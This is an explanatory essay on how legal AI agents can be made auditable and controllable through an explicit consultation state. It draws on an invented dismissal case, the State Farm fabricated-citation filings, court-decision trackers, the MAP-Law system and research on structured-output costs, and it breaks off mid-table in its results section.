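# Auditability and Controllability of Legal AI Agents

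## What happens in a legal consultation, and what an AI agent leaves unrecorded

A legal AI agent is a language model that handles a legal question in several steps, such as asking, searching and drafting. The model produces text in reply to text, and the software around it lets it question a client, search a legal database and use the answers. Most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI tools at work, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), and people who represent themselves in court use the same tools, often because they cannot get a lawyer.

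Controllability and auditability matter when something goes wrong with a legal AI agent. Controllability is how far people or rules can determine the agent's next step, correct its state or stop it. Auditability is how far the agent leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct and check what it did. An agent that works through ordinary chat has little of either. Some researchers argue that it should keep a running account of what it has established and what is still missing, in a form that people can inspect and change.

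Such an account would not by itself make the advice good. An agent can follow every rule its supervisors set and still get the law wrong, and it can display reasoning that had little to do with its answer. Evidence rarely settles more than one of three questions: whether the process was controlled, whether the displayed reasoning produced the advice, and whether the advice was right.

### A dismissal dispute in a lawyer's office

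The following case is invented, and so is its rule, which is simpler than real employment law. Dana, a warehouse worker, tells a lawyer that her employer "let her go" five weeks ago after she complained about unpaid overtime. She wants to know whether she can do anything about it. In her jurisdiction a worker wins compensation for unfair dismissal if she meets five conditions:

- she was an employee, not a self-employed contractor;
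- the employer ended the job, and she did not resign;
- she had at least twelve months' service;
- the employer had no fair reason, or gave her no hearing;
- she files her claim within three months of the dismissal.

The lawyer first identifies the issues. Dana's story contains at least two, the dismissal and the overtime, and the lawyer takes the dismissal first because a deadline is already running. The lawyer then splits that issue into legal elements, the conditions the law requires for a claim or defence to succeed. The dismissal claim has five elements, and Dana needs all of them.

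The lawyer asks about each element, including who set Dana's hours, how the employer paid her, and exactly what the manager wrote. Dana says she started "about a year ago". A careful lawyer asks for the exact date, because the threshold is twelve months and the outcome of the case could depend on it. Her contract turns out to be eleven months old, but before that she worked in the same warehouse for three months through an employment agency.

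The gap in the facts now raises the legal question of whether agency time counts towards the twelve months. The lawyer looks for authority (a statute or court decision that settles the point), reads it, and checks that no later decision has overturned it. Suppose a court has held that agency time counts if the work was the same. Dana then needs proof of the agency months, but she has no payslips from them.

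The lawyer must now decide whether he or she has enough information to advise Dana. There is no formula for this. The deadline is about eight weeks away, so spending a few days looking for payslips would do little harm, but waiting two months for them could lose her the claim. The lawyer tells Dana that she probably has a claim, that it depends on the agency period, and that she should get the payslips this week but file before the deadline even if they do not arrive.

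### The same job done by a language-model agent

An agent goes through a similar sequence in a loop. The surrounding program gives the model a text containing its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any earlier searches. The model writes the next step, which may be a question for Dana, a search query or the final advice. The program either shows Dana the question and adds her reply to the text, or runs the search and adds the results. Then the model receives the longer text and writes again.

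In the search step, called retrieval, the program compares the query with a collection of statutes and cases, by matching words or comparing numerical representations of meaning, and gives the model the closest passages to work from when it writes. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats retrieval as the main remedy for two weaknesses of a model working alone. The model's knowledge stops changing when training ends, while the law keeps changing, and the model sometimes cites authorities that do not exist. Because it has read thousands of citations in training, it can produce a well-formed one even when no such case exists.

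Retrieval does not guarantee the right text. A query about twelve months' service may return a leading decision on the threshold and miss the one on agency workers, since closeness to the query is not the same as legal relevance. The basic mechanism also does not force the model to stick to the passages it receives.

Liu and colleagues report that developers also add planning and memory for long tasks. Planning breaks a job into smaller goals, and memory carries context from one stage to the next. Some systems also use separate models to extract the legal rule, analyse the facts and combine the two. According to the survey, developers add this structure because models working alone do not reliably grasp legal theory, including the elements of a claim and how they relate.

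In the simplest design, though, the consultation ends when the model writes advice instead of another question, and nothing outside the model controls when that happens.

### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose the agent asks Dana when she lost her job, how long she had worked there and whether anyone held a hearing. She answers "five weeks ago", "about a year" and "no". The agent then tells her she has a strong claim and cites a real decision on hearings.

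The transcript records every word of this exchange, but a reader cannot tell from it how the model handled the first element. The model may have inferred from the word "employer" that Dana was an employee, treated the point as too unlikely to matter, or never considered it. The transcript would contain the same three questions and the same advice in each case. The same problem applies to the second element. For the third, "about a year" was evidently treated as twelve months, but a reader cannot tell whether any step in the process detected the uncertainty.

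It is also unclear why the agent stopped asking questions and answered. Every element may have seemed satisfied, the program may have capped the number of questions, or training may have made an answer the most likely next text. A log of the agent's searches would help somewhat, because it would show whether a query returned nothing or the agent never searched for agency work. But it would not connect the searches to elements unless someone had designed it to. One could ask the agent afterwards why it stopped, but the reply would be newly written text that might not describe what actually produced the answer. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how accurately an explanation describes that process.

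The transcript lacks the consultation state, which is a account of what has been established at a given moment, including the facts, the legal elements, the evidence, and the links between them, and of what is still missing. A lawyer remembers much of this and writes some of it in notes. In a chat agent, it is scattered through the conversation or held in the model's internal computations. An explicit state is a consultation state stored in a form that people and programs can read. Dana's might look like this after the lawyer has asked about her contract but before the search for authority.

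| Legal element | Facts so far | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee, not contractor | Fixed shifts, monthly wage | Contract | Supported |
| Employer ended the job | Manager told her not to come back | Email | Supported |
| Twelve months' service | Eleven months direct, three through an agency | Contract; no agency payslips | Open: does agency time count? |
| No fair reason, or no hearing | Dana reports no hearing | Her word only | Open: ask for the employer's letter |
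| Claim within three months | Dismissed five weeks ago | Date of the email | Supported if she files in the next eight weeks |

Element coverage is the share of required legal elements that the system marks as supported. Here it has marked three of the five, so coverage is 60 per cent. Dana needs every element, so her claim can be certain to fail even at 80 per cent coverage. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the system's marks are correct.

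A table like this gives people a way to control the agent. A supervisor can set a rule that the agent may not advise while any row is open. A lawyer who notices that the system has accepted "about a year" as twelve months can change that row, and the program can then make the next question about the contract. MAP-Law, a research system built around an explicit state, is one attempt at this kind of steering. These controls work only if the agent's behaviour depends on the table. Changing a row has no effect if the program only displays the table while the model keeps working from the chat.

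Auditability concerns what someone can find out later. Suppose Dana loses, and a second lawyer wants to know whether the agency months were ever in the agent's input. The current table is not enough, because it holds only the latest version of each row. The lawyer needs an audit record, which is the stored evidence of the agent's steps, inputs, sources and approvals, with some assurance that nobody rewrote it after the claim failed.

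Outcome correctness is whether the advice is legally right for the client's actual situation. Suppose the legislature raised the service threshold to two years last spring, but the agent's database still holds the old text. The agent could fill every row, obey every rule and leave a complete record, yet still tell Dana she has a claim when she doesn't. A bare chatbot might happen to give her the right answer but leave no usable record of how it got there.

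### The State Farm filings in Los Angeles

In one real case, lawyers used AI for court filings rather than a client consultation, and nobody could tell from the filings what the tool had done. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658* lists the lawsuit as Meni-Siliga v. A's Contractor, Inc. It arose from a fire-damaged house in Carson, California. The owner, Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga, alleged that delays involving her insurer, State Farm, contributed to the repairs never being finished. State Farm disputed liability.

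LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) reports that her lawyers discovered the errors. According to Brinsa's blog article *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, they told the Los Angeles Superior Court on 7 August 2026 that they could not find cases the insurer had cited. Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's outside lawyers, then reviewed the papers. She reported seven citations to nonexistent cases across eight filings, as well as wrong case names and quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions. The firm apologised and filed corrected versions. A Los Angeles judge later ordered an attorney for State Farm to pay $999.99. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* notes that this is one cent below the threshold for mandatory notice to the State Bar of California.

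Robinson had used Irys, a product built for legal work, rather than a general chatbot. By Brinsa's account, she said she had mistakenly believed that Irys was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, the commercial legal database, and that it checked citations internally. Her account deserves some caution because she was explaining her own mistake after her opponents had exposed it. But she also admitted failing to verify the citations and accepted responsibility, according to Property Insurance Coverage Law, a blog that summarises the Los Angeles Times report.

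If Robinson's account is accurate, she thought a check had taken place, and nothing in the drafts indicated otherwise. According to Brinsa, Irys's current documentation describes two separate functions, a citation checker and a case-law search that runs on CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. A lawyer could easily run the search and assume the citations had been checked too. Public accounts from that August do not establish which functions Robinson used or had available, so outsiders could not tell whether the citation check failed or never ran. An audit record of the drafting session could have shown which happened.

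An explicit state would not necessarily have prevented the error. A table of elements and authorities can include an invented case as easily as a real one, and marking its row "supported" might have made the case look more credible. Catching a nonexistent case requires checking the citation against an outside source. Hicks describes a service that does this, run by the Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener. It compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it cannot find. If the state had recorded whether each citation had been checked this way, it might have corrected Robinson's belief, provided she looked at it. This design is plausible, but the State Farm case did not test it.

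### How many such decisions there are

The usual source for the scale of the problem is *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court and tribunal decisions worldwide that deal with AI-fabricated material. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company that analysed the database, counted 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States. The database therefore grew by about five entries a day, although some of the additions may be older decisions that came to light late. In mid-November Hicks put the total at more than 2,000, with over 800 involving licensed lawyers and most of the rest involving people who represented themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate British tracker, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October.

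These figures count decisions, not punished lawyers, and an entry may record only a warning. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries that involve a lawyer. The figures also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. They are better read as a minimum, because courts overlook many fabrications and pass over others without comment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog.

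Vaquill could identify a named tool in only 117 of those 587 entries; most of the others list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". In four out of five cases, then, the public record does not establish which program produced the text, let alone what steps it took. ChatGPT is the most common of the named tools, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers, so Robinson's experience with a specialised tool was not an isolated case.

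Fabricated citations are also the easiest kind of error to catch. Hicks lists them alongside real cases that do not support the point, real cases that a later court has set aside, and weak arguments that concede something the client needed. Looking up a citation exposes only fabrication, and catching a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. Most errors in a consultation resemble these weak arguments, and they may never reach a court. If an agent fails to ask Dana about her agency months and tells her that eleven months is too short, she will probably not file, and no judge will see the advice.

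## The arguments for exposing the consultation state

Dana asked for advice because she does not know the rule, so she would have trouble noticing if an agent wrongly told her that eleven months' service is too short. She may learn of the mistake only after the deadline has passed, if at all. This is one reason researchers want legal AI agents in particular to show their consultation state.

Another argument is that a legal conclusion has to rest on reasons and authority. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that courts have to show that a result fits the governing rules and precedents, and may not simply choose the one that feels morally best. A weather forecaster can earn trust through a good record alone, but even a correct legal conclusion is no use to Dana before a tribunal if the adviser gives no reasons for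 it.

Getting most legal elements right also does not make up for getting one wrong. *MAP-Law* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that a single missing element may change the conclusion. A start date that is wrong by a few weeks can turn a good claim into a hopeless one.

Each of these features also appears in other fields. Patients can rarely spot a wrong diagnosis, and one wrong entry can make a whole tax return wrong. Law combines all three, so the case for visible reasoning is stronger there, though only in degree.

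### Finding errors and correcting them in time

The simplest argument for an explicit state is that a reviewer can find errors in it. This assumes that the advice depends on separate elements, that the state shows how the agent marked each one, and that a wrong mark is easier to spot than a wrong conclusion. For example, a supervisor who reads "twelve months' service: supported, because the client said about a year" can see at once that "about a year" may be less than twelve months. If the supervisor saw only "you have a strong claim", they would have to redo much of the consultation to test it.

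Chen and colleagues automated a version of this for Chinese criminal cases. In their system, L4M, one language model extracts facts and statutes from the prosecution's point of view and another from the defence's. A third turns the results into logical formulas. A program called a solver then checks whether the formulas can all be true together. If they can't, it returns the smallest set of statements that conflict. The system traces these to their source text and sends them back to the responsible model for revision. After three rounds, human lawyers can step in.

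In the paper's worked example, this kind of check missed the difference between the sentence the system proposed and the one the court imposed. A man with earlier drug convictions had sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets for 1,000 yuan. The formulas were consistent, and the system proposed two years in prison and a fine of 10,000 yuan. The court had imposed one year and two months and a fine of 11,000 yuan. Both prison terms fall within the statutory range of up to three years, so the solver had no contradiction to find.

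The error-finding argument therefore succeeds only if the list of elements is complete and the reviewer knows enough about the law and the client to recognise a wrong mark. It does not require that the marks produced the advice, because a reviewer can see that Dana's service is unproven whatever happened inside the model.

The argument from intervention is that a lawyer can correct the state before the client acts on the advice, when a correction is still easy. It also assumes that the lawyer knows something the agent does not, and that changing the state changes what the agent does next.

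*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from American criminal courts, where judges use a proprietary program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. They could see the omission if the model were visible. COMPAS also takes more than 130 inputs, which people enter by hand. If they get one entry in a hundred wrong, more than half of all questionnaires will contain at least one error. People can correct these errors only if they can see the entries.

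Intervention also requires someone who can correct the state, and many users have no lawyer. Dana could correct her own start date but not a wrong rule about agency time. Even in a law firm, the benefit disappears if checking the state takes as long as doing the consultation.

### Responsibility and trust

After something goes wrong, a client, court or insurer may want to establish what the agent did and who approved it. In the State Farm case, outsiders could not tell what the tool had done.

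Information alone is not enough for this purpose. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* separates providing information from the later stage, in which people question and challenge the logic of a decision, and argues that the main difficulty with algorithms arises in that later stage. A log of 400 model calls provides plenty of information, but Dana's second lawyer needs to ask why the agent treated "about a year" as twelve months, so the records have to connect the agent's steps to the legal question.

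The responsibility argument also requires that nobody altered the record afterwards, that it names the person who approved the advice, and that this person had a real chance to check the advice. Liu and colleagues describe designs that make a human the final arbiter and so preserve legal accountability. But a lawyer who approves forty consultations in an afternoon may be accountable for all of them without having examined any. The record would then show whom to blame but provide little evidence of whether anyone had checked. When these requirements are met, the argument holds even if the advice was wrong, which is when people are most likely to need the record.

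The argument from trust is that people should be able to rely on advice for reasons they can check. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that people have better grounds to trust an algorithm when someone can justify its decisions than when its workings are merely transparent. This supports exposing the consultation state, because Dana can check the statement that her contract began eleven months ago, whereas she can do nothing with the billions of numbers inside a language model.

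The aim is calibrated trust rather than simply more trust. Dana needs to rely on advice when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. The state can help with that only if it looks different when the advice is bad and readers notice the difference. A tidy table can also make an invented case seem credible, so only user studies can establish whether exposing the state helps on balance.

### The British Nationality Act program

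The idea of a legal program that shows its reasons is much older than language models. In the 1980s researchers built legal expert systems, which apply hand-written rules to facts that a user supplies. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known example, in which a team at Imperial College London turned the act into software. Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages in two months in 1983, with no expert legal help.

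Each rule has one conclusion and a set of conditions. In simplified form, one of them reads:

> A person is a British citizen **if** the person was born in the United Kingdom, **and** the birth was on or after the date the act took effect, **and** a parent was then a British citizen or settled in the country.

The program works backwards from the conclusion. To show that Peter is a citizen, it finds a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each condition, using other rules, stored facts or questions to the user. If the program asks who Peter's father is, the user can type "why" to see the rule it is trying to satisfy. After the program answers, the user can type "how" to see the rule and facts behind the answer, and ask "how" again about any of those facts.

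The derivation on the screen is the computation itself, so the displayed reasoning produced the answer. Whether the answer is right still depends on the user's facts and on the translation of the statute.

The act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as a citizen unless someone shows otherwise. A straightforward translation would have done the opposite, because the program normally treated anything it could not prove as false. When nobody knew who the parents were, it could not prove that either of them qualified, so it would conclude that neither did and would not recognise the baby as a citizen. The team got around this by asking the user some of the negative questions directly. A consultation state needs the same care, since "Dana has no proof of agency work" and "Dana did no agency work" have very different consequences.

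Sergot and colleagues had chosen a favourable test case. The act was fairly self-contained, and in the summer of 1983 there was no case law on it. They did not try to define vague conditions like good character, and instead let the program give qualified answers, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". They never meant the program to become a fully functional system.

Even so, the rules became hard to maintain. A late section of the act allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry, so "parent of" had to become "parent of on a certain date", and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. With hundreds of rules in place, it was "largely a matter of luck" whether a small change was easy. About 150 rules ran on the team's microcomputer. The full act needed about 500, and by publication the team had moved on to other laws without running all of them.

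Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, gives broader reasons why such systems stayed narrow. Their rules were static while courts kept reinterpreting the law, and their designers seldom studied what lawyers needed. Barristers he and a colleague interviewed valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of the legal rules, and stressed how much depended on the facts and the judge. Leith had argued against the Imperial College group in print in the 1980s, and his claim that legal expert systems had no success at all is partisan. But Popple (1990), in *Legal Expert Systems*, also argued that a rule-based approach was inadequate.

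Users also faced a practical limit, because they had to supply their facts as answers to fixed questions. A language model removes much of that limit, since it can read "they let me go" and propose that the employer ended the job. But it also makes the system opaque again, because nobody can type "how" and see the computation that led from Dana's words to the mark in the table.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

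Rudin's COMPAS examples are part of a general argument about high-stakes decisions. When a model is too complicated to follow, or its owner keeps it secret, developers often build a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin argues that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, it could replace it. An explanation that matches 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

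A model can closely match another model's results while reaching them in a different way. ProPublica journalists built a model that approximated COMPAS scores using race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She recommends interpretable models, which people can follow directly. She considers it largely a myth that such models are less accurate, and reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

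Rudin makes the accuracy claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of convictions, unlike Dana's rambling account of her dismissal. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that interpretable models cannot adequately handle many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors should use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* adds that nobody has rigorously defined an interpretable model.

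So Rudin's argument applies better to what happens after the language model has extracted the facts, and it does not show that a legal agent should do without the model. A few readable rules can be used to check whether all five of Dana's rows are complete and whether the agent may advise yet. The argument also counts against a table that is only for display. If the model fills in the table after reaching a conclusion, the table is an explanation of a black box, with all the faults Rudin describes.

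### Whether human lawyers do any better

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) objects that people ask more of machines than of each other. The reasons people give do not reveal the thinking behind their decisions. A loan officer may be swayed within seconds by an applicant's clothes, and people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A lawyer might likewise sense that Dana's case is weak and only then find the element that explains why. If clients accept that from lawyers, it seems unfair to demand more from software.

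Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that human opacity is at least familiar, because the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable and similar from person to person, while AI systems change fast and differ from one another. Hill asserts this without measuring it, and his leading example, an AI that destroys humanity, is very different from a dismissal claim. Fabricated citations are a more relevant example, since a tired lawyer may misread a case but is unlikely to cite seven nonexistent ones without knowing it.

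A more direct reply is also available: an explicit state requires no more than lawyers already provide. Zerilli and colleagues object to demands for a system's inner workings, but they accept that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis, and they want algorithms to give the sort of reasons that people give each other. A table of elements, facts and authorities is much closer to a lawyer's file than to a record of a system's inner workings. Their objection does apply to anyone who presents the table as a view of the model's thinking.

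In one respect it is reasonable to ask more of an agent than of a lawyer, because a developer can easily run a test on an agent that nobody can run on a lawyer. The developer can change one row, rerun the same consultation several times, and see whether the advice changes.

### Legal concepts with unclear edges

A fixed list of elements must also handle what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the open texture of law. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt". His example, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) repeats, is a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, toy cars or a tank used as a war memorial. *Metis AI* (2026) makes the more general point that a norm does not determine its own application in a new kind of case.

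*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that legislators use words such as "reasonable" and "fair" to leave room for judgement, and that nobody can break these words down into well-defined factors. If so, neither better retrieval nor an agent that works in steps would solve the problem. On this view, the row "no fair reason" in Dana's table only names a judgement that someone still has to make, and marking the row "supported" hides this.

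The agent can give a qualified answer, like those of Sergot and colleagues, by leaving the row open and telling Dana that her claim depends on whether a tribunal would find the employer's reason fair. It can also fill the row with what courts have decided. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025) has a model read past rulings and extract the judge's reasons for applying or refusing to apply a vague term, such as whether a place counted as a "dwelling". The model then interprets the term based on many such rulings. A lawyer can compare the result with the client's facts, although a new case may still differ from all the old ones.

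A third reply is to limit formal treatment to the rules that suit it. *Closing the Loop* suggests deadlines, tax computations, eligibility rules and statutory cross-references. That would cover Dana's three-month deadline but not the fairness of her dismissal. Leith would distrust even this division, since he thinks Hart's followers exaggerated how much law is settled. Whether a rule looks clear can depend on how much the other side will pay to contest it. One barrister Leith interviewed described disputes over alcohol licences in which well-funded parties fought over the smallest points, even though courts had defined every word of the statute.

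The objection from open texture is strongest against reporting element coverage as a number, because a count of supported rows treats a date and a contested judgement the same way. It also applies to any list that nobody can extend once the consultation has begun. Cheng and colleagues kept the list fixed in their experiments, and say that in real use expert templates, local rules or a separate issue-spotting module must supply or verify it. The objection is weaker against a table that lets a lawyer add rows, record arguments on both sides and leave a question open.

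### What a required structure costs

The most technical objection is that filling in a structure may make the model reason worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared ten models' free-form answers with their answers in four required formats, including JSON, a layout of named fields that programs can read. The tasks covered mathematics, science, logic and writing. All six models with downloadable weights did worse on average when they had to use a format. Asking for the format caused most of this loss, even without software to enforce it. Three of the four commercial models showed little or no loss when they were only asked for the format.

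In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that how much accuracy a model loses when it uses JSON depends on its spare capacity. On hard competition mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 per cent with or without JSON, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent with JSON. Equally detailed instructions in plain prose lowered Haiku's score only to 80.7 per cent, so the length of the prompt explains little of the drop. On a harder competition, the stronger Opus 4.7 also fell with JSON, from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent.

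Lee and colleagues had found no such loss for Haiku 4.5, which did slightly better with JSON on their mathematics problems. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Fan used harder problems and a long form with fields for known values, method and verified steps, and much of Haiku's loss came from answers that hit a length limit. The length limit cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with enough room to finish every answer. With a lighter JSON requirement, it lost nine points, which was not statistically significant. A consultation state with elements, evidence and links resembles the long form more than the lighter requirement.

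None of these experiments involved a legal consultation. The closest test is Fan's set of multiple-choice questions in law, physics and philosophy, where JSON lowered GPT-4o's score by about 11 points and GPT-4o-mini's by about 19 but did not hurt Sonnet's or Haiku's. Newer models probably have more spare capacity, though a long, complicated case could use it up. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies "wrong answer, valid schema" as the outcome to worry about in small models. In Dana's case, that would be a complete, correctly formatted table with a mistake in the third row.

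Both teams found that models do better when they reason freely first and fill in the format afterwards. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80 per cent of Haiku's loss and 87 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. But it also weakens the case for the table. If the model reaches its advice in free text and completes the table later, the table is an after-the-fact explanation of the kind Rudin warns about, and a lawyer who edits it doesn't change the advice.

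Working in rounds could reduce the conflict. In each round, the model would reason freely about Dana's latest answer and then update the table. The program would use only the table to decide whether to ask, search or advise, so each new step would depend on the recorded state even if the model's reasoning within the round did not match what it wrote down.

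## How an explicit state steers a consultation, and how one design was tested

MAP-Law runs a consultation in roughly this kind of round, although the program keeps the table and the model mainly chooses the next action. Cheng and colleagues released it in May 2026 to deal with a common fault in legal agents, which is searching a fixed number of times regardless of what the case needs. An agent that always searches three times may stop before it finds the rule on agency work, or may keep collecting decisions about hearings long after it has enough.

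### The map and the choice of the next step

Cheng and colleagues call their consultation state a map. They use "evidence" more broadly than a courtroom would, to include statutes, past cases, short policy notes and facts extracted from the conversation. Facts, evidence and links accumulate during the consultation, while the list of elements stays fixed.

Each element has a support status (unsupported, partially supported or fully supported) and a short note of what is missing. For Dana's third element, the note might read "authority on whether agency time counts". The map also has entries for the legal issue as a whole and for retrieval goals, which state what the agent still needs to find for an element.

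At the start of each round, the program writes the map as text and gives it to the model with the client's query, the round number and the current scores. The instructions tell the model to prioritize elements that lack support. The model must reply in JSON with fields for an action, its reasoning, the target element and a search query. The main actions are to search for statutes, search for cases, ask the client for clarification and write the conclusion. An appendix also lists searching the web and extracting a fact from the conversation. The program carries out the action, links anything it finds to the elements and updates their status. A statute search returns up to three items.

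The map narrows each search. Dana talks mostly about overtime and dismissal, so a query based on her whole story would probably return material on those topics. A query based on the missing-evidence note is directly about agency work.

The model and the program share control of the agent. The model reads the map and chooses the next action, while the program calculates the scores and can end the search regardless of the model's choice. If a lawyer changes Dana's third element from "fully supported" to "unsupported", the program's score falls at once, so the search is less likely to end. The model also receives the change, but it doesn't have to target that element next. Cheng and colleagues report no experiment in which a person edited the map, so the effect of such corrections remains untested.

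The map also provides an audit trail. For every search, the program records the round, the evidence it found and the elements it linked to that evidence. A reviewer can then reconstruct which elements were open in the second round, what the agent searched for to address them, and which condition ended the search. A reviewer could not learn any of this from Dana's chat transcript. However, Cheng and colleagues describe no protection against later changes to the records, such as a tamper-evident log. The "reasoning" field also holds the model's own account of its choice, which may not be the real explanation.

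### Coverage, gain and the stopping rule

The program calculates three scores. The first is element coverage, the share of required elements that are covered. An element counts as covered when the facts and the retrieved evidence together satisfy its criterion. The second score is evidence validity coverage:

> evidence validity coverage = evidence items that match at least one element ÷ all selected evidence items

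The score measures only whether evidence is connected to an element, which is less than its name suggests. A repealed statute therefore counts in full if its wording matches.

The third score, marginal gain, estimates how much the latest round helped. It is the average overlap between the new evidence and the still unresolved elements. The program measures overlap largely by counting shared characters. It links evidence to elements using a similar comparison and a check for matching legal terms.

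These scores feed a single rule:

> The consultation stops if element coverage is at least 0.85 and evidence validity coverage is at least 0.70, or if marginal gain was below 0.05 in each of the last two rounds, or after seven rounds.

The model can also end the search itself by choosing to write the conclusion. Its instructions permit this only when coverage is "sufficient" (0.7 or more), but the published algorithm accepts the model's choice to conclude at any coverage level.

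### Dana's claim in three rounds

The following run is an illustration with invented numbers, not output from MAP-Law. It starts with Dana's five elements and her opening message, in which she writes that her employer let her go five weeks ago after she complained about overtime.

| Round | Action | What comes back | Element coverage | Evidence validity coverage | Marginal gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
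| 1 | Search statutes on dismissal | Provisions on who is an employee, unfair dismissal and the time limit | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Ask Dana about her hours, her service and any hearing | Fixed shifts; eleven months direct, three through an agency; no hearing | 3/5 = 0.60 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Search cases on agency work | A decision on dismissal hearings; a decision on agency workers' holiday pay | 4/5 = 0.80 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 0.12 |

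In the first round, the provisions and Dana's message cover two elements, that the employer ended the job and that she can still file in time. In the second, her three answers become three evidence items. The fixed shifts show that she was an employee. Her service is only partly supported because nobody has established whether agency time counts. The only evidence that she had no hearing is her own statement.

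The third search targets agency time but doesn't find the right decision. It returns a ruling that employers must prove they held a hearing, so the program marks the fourth element as covered. The holiday-pay decision matches nothing, which lowers evidence validity coverage to seven of eight items. If the hearing ruling has a gain of 0.24 and the holiday-pay decision has a gain of zero, the average gain for the round is 0.12.

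At this point the program does not stop the search, because coverage of 0.80 is below 0.85 and the gains are well above 0.05. But the model's instructions allow it to conclude, since 0.80 is above 0.7. If the model concludes now, Dana receives advice while the question that decides her claim is still open. If it searches again and finds the decision on agency time, coverage reaches 5/5 and the program stops the search. If it searches twice more and finds almost nothing, the low-gain condition ends the search with coverage at 0.80.

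### Stopping with an element missing

With one element missing out of *n*, coverage is (*n* − 1)/*n*. That is about 0.83 for six elements, just under the threshold, and about 0.86 for seven. The program can therefore stop with one element missing whenever a claim has seven or more. The model's instructions use a looser threshold of 0.7, which allows a conclusion with one element missing when a claim has four or more, since 3/4 is 0.75. With seven elements, it allows two to be missing, even though the absence of either could defeat the claim.

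The low-gain condition stops the program after two searches in a row return irrelevant material, even if no element is covered. Stopping may be the right decision, because sometimes no authority exists and further searching wastes money. But the client then needs to know which point is unsettled, and Cheng and colleagues describe no rule that makes the final response mention it.

*Never the Number* (2026), a general design for systems whose answers people take as fact, is much stricter. Its state must let a program test whether a question is complete and list what is missing. Until the state is complete, the system asks for a missing item or tells the user which questions it can answer. Even then, it asks the user to confirm the question before answering. This removes the arithmetic problem, but applying it to every element would suit Dana badly. Her lawyer advised her to file before the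 deadline even if the payslips had not arrived, and she could lose the claim if an agent gave no advice until it had all five elements. A better rule would let the agent advise while an element is still open, as long as the advice names that element.

Coverage is also a flawed measure of progress because it counts only support for a claim, and a consultation can end with the finding that the claim fails. Suppose a court has held that agency time does not count. Dana's third element then fails, so the lawyer has nothing left to find out and should advise her that she has no claim. If the program correctly leaves the element uncovered, coverage stays at 0.80 and the case looks unfinished. If the program relies on shared words, it may mark the element as covered, because the ruling uses nearly the same words as one holding that agency time does count.

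JusticeAgent, a later system for criminal cases described in *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by labelling each element of an offence as open, found or unestablished. The investigation ends when no element is open, so an element can be finished without being satisfied. Unlike a coverage score, which treats elements as interchangeable, the edges of the system's graph also record which elements depend on others. For example, the seriousness of an injury depends on there being an injury.

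### Fifty invented labour disputes

Cheng and colleagues tested MAP-Law on 50 synthetic consultations in Chinese labour law. A generator built them from templates for common disputes, including unpaid wages, work injuries and wrongful dismissal. Each consultation had a short query, lists of the required elements and key statutes, and one to three turns of clarification. All the systems searched the same simulated collection of statutes, cases and policy notes.

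The researchers gave MAP-Law the elements in advance. They also wrote a prompt for having a model infer the elements from the client's query, but used it only for exploration. The reported tests therefore concern the search for support after someone has identified the elements.

In the main version, the language model DeepSeek V4-Pro chose the actions. In another, fixed rules chose them, and the search query consisted of the element's label and its missing-evidence note. The remaining systems had no map, and three of them searched for a set number of rounds.

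| System | Element coverage | Evidence validity coverage | Average rounds | Average evidence items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map, model chooses actions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.36 | 7.08 |
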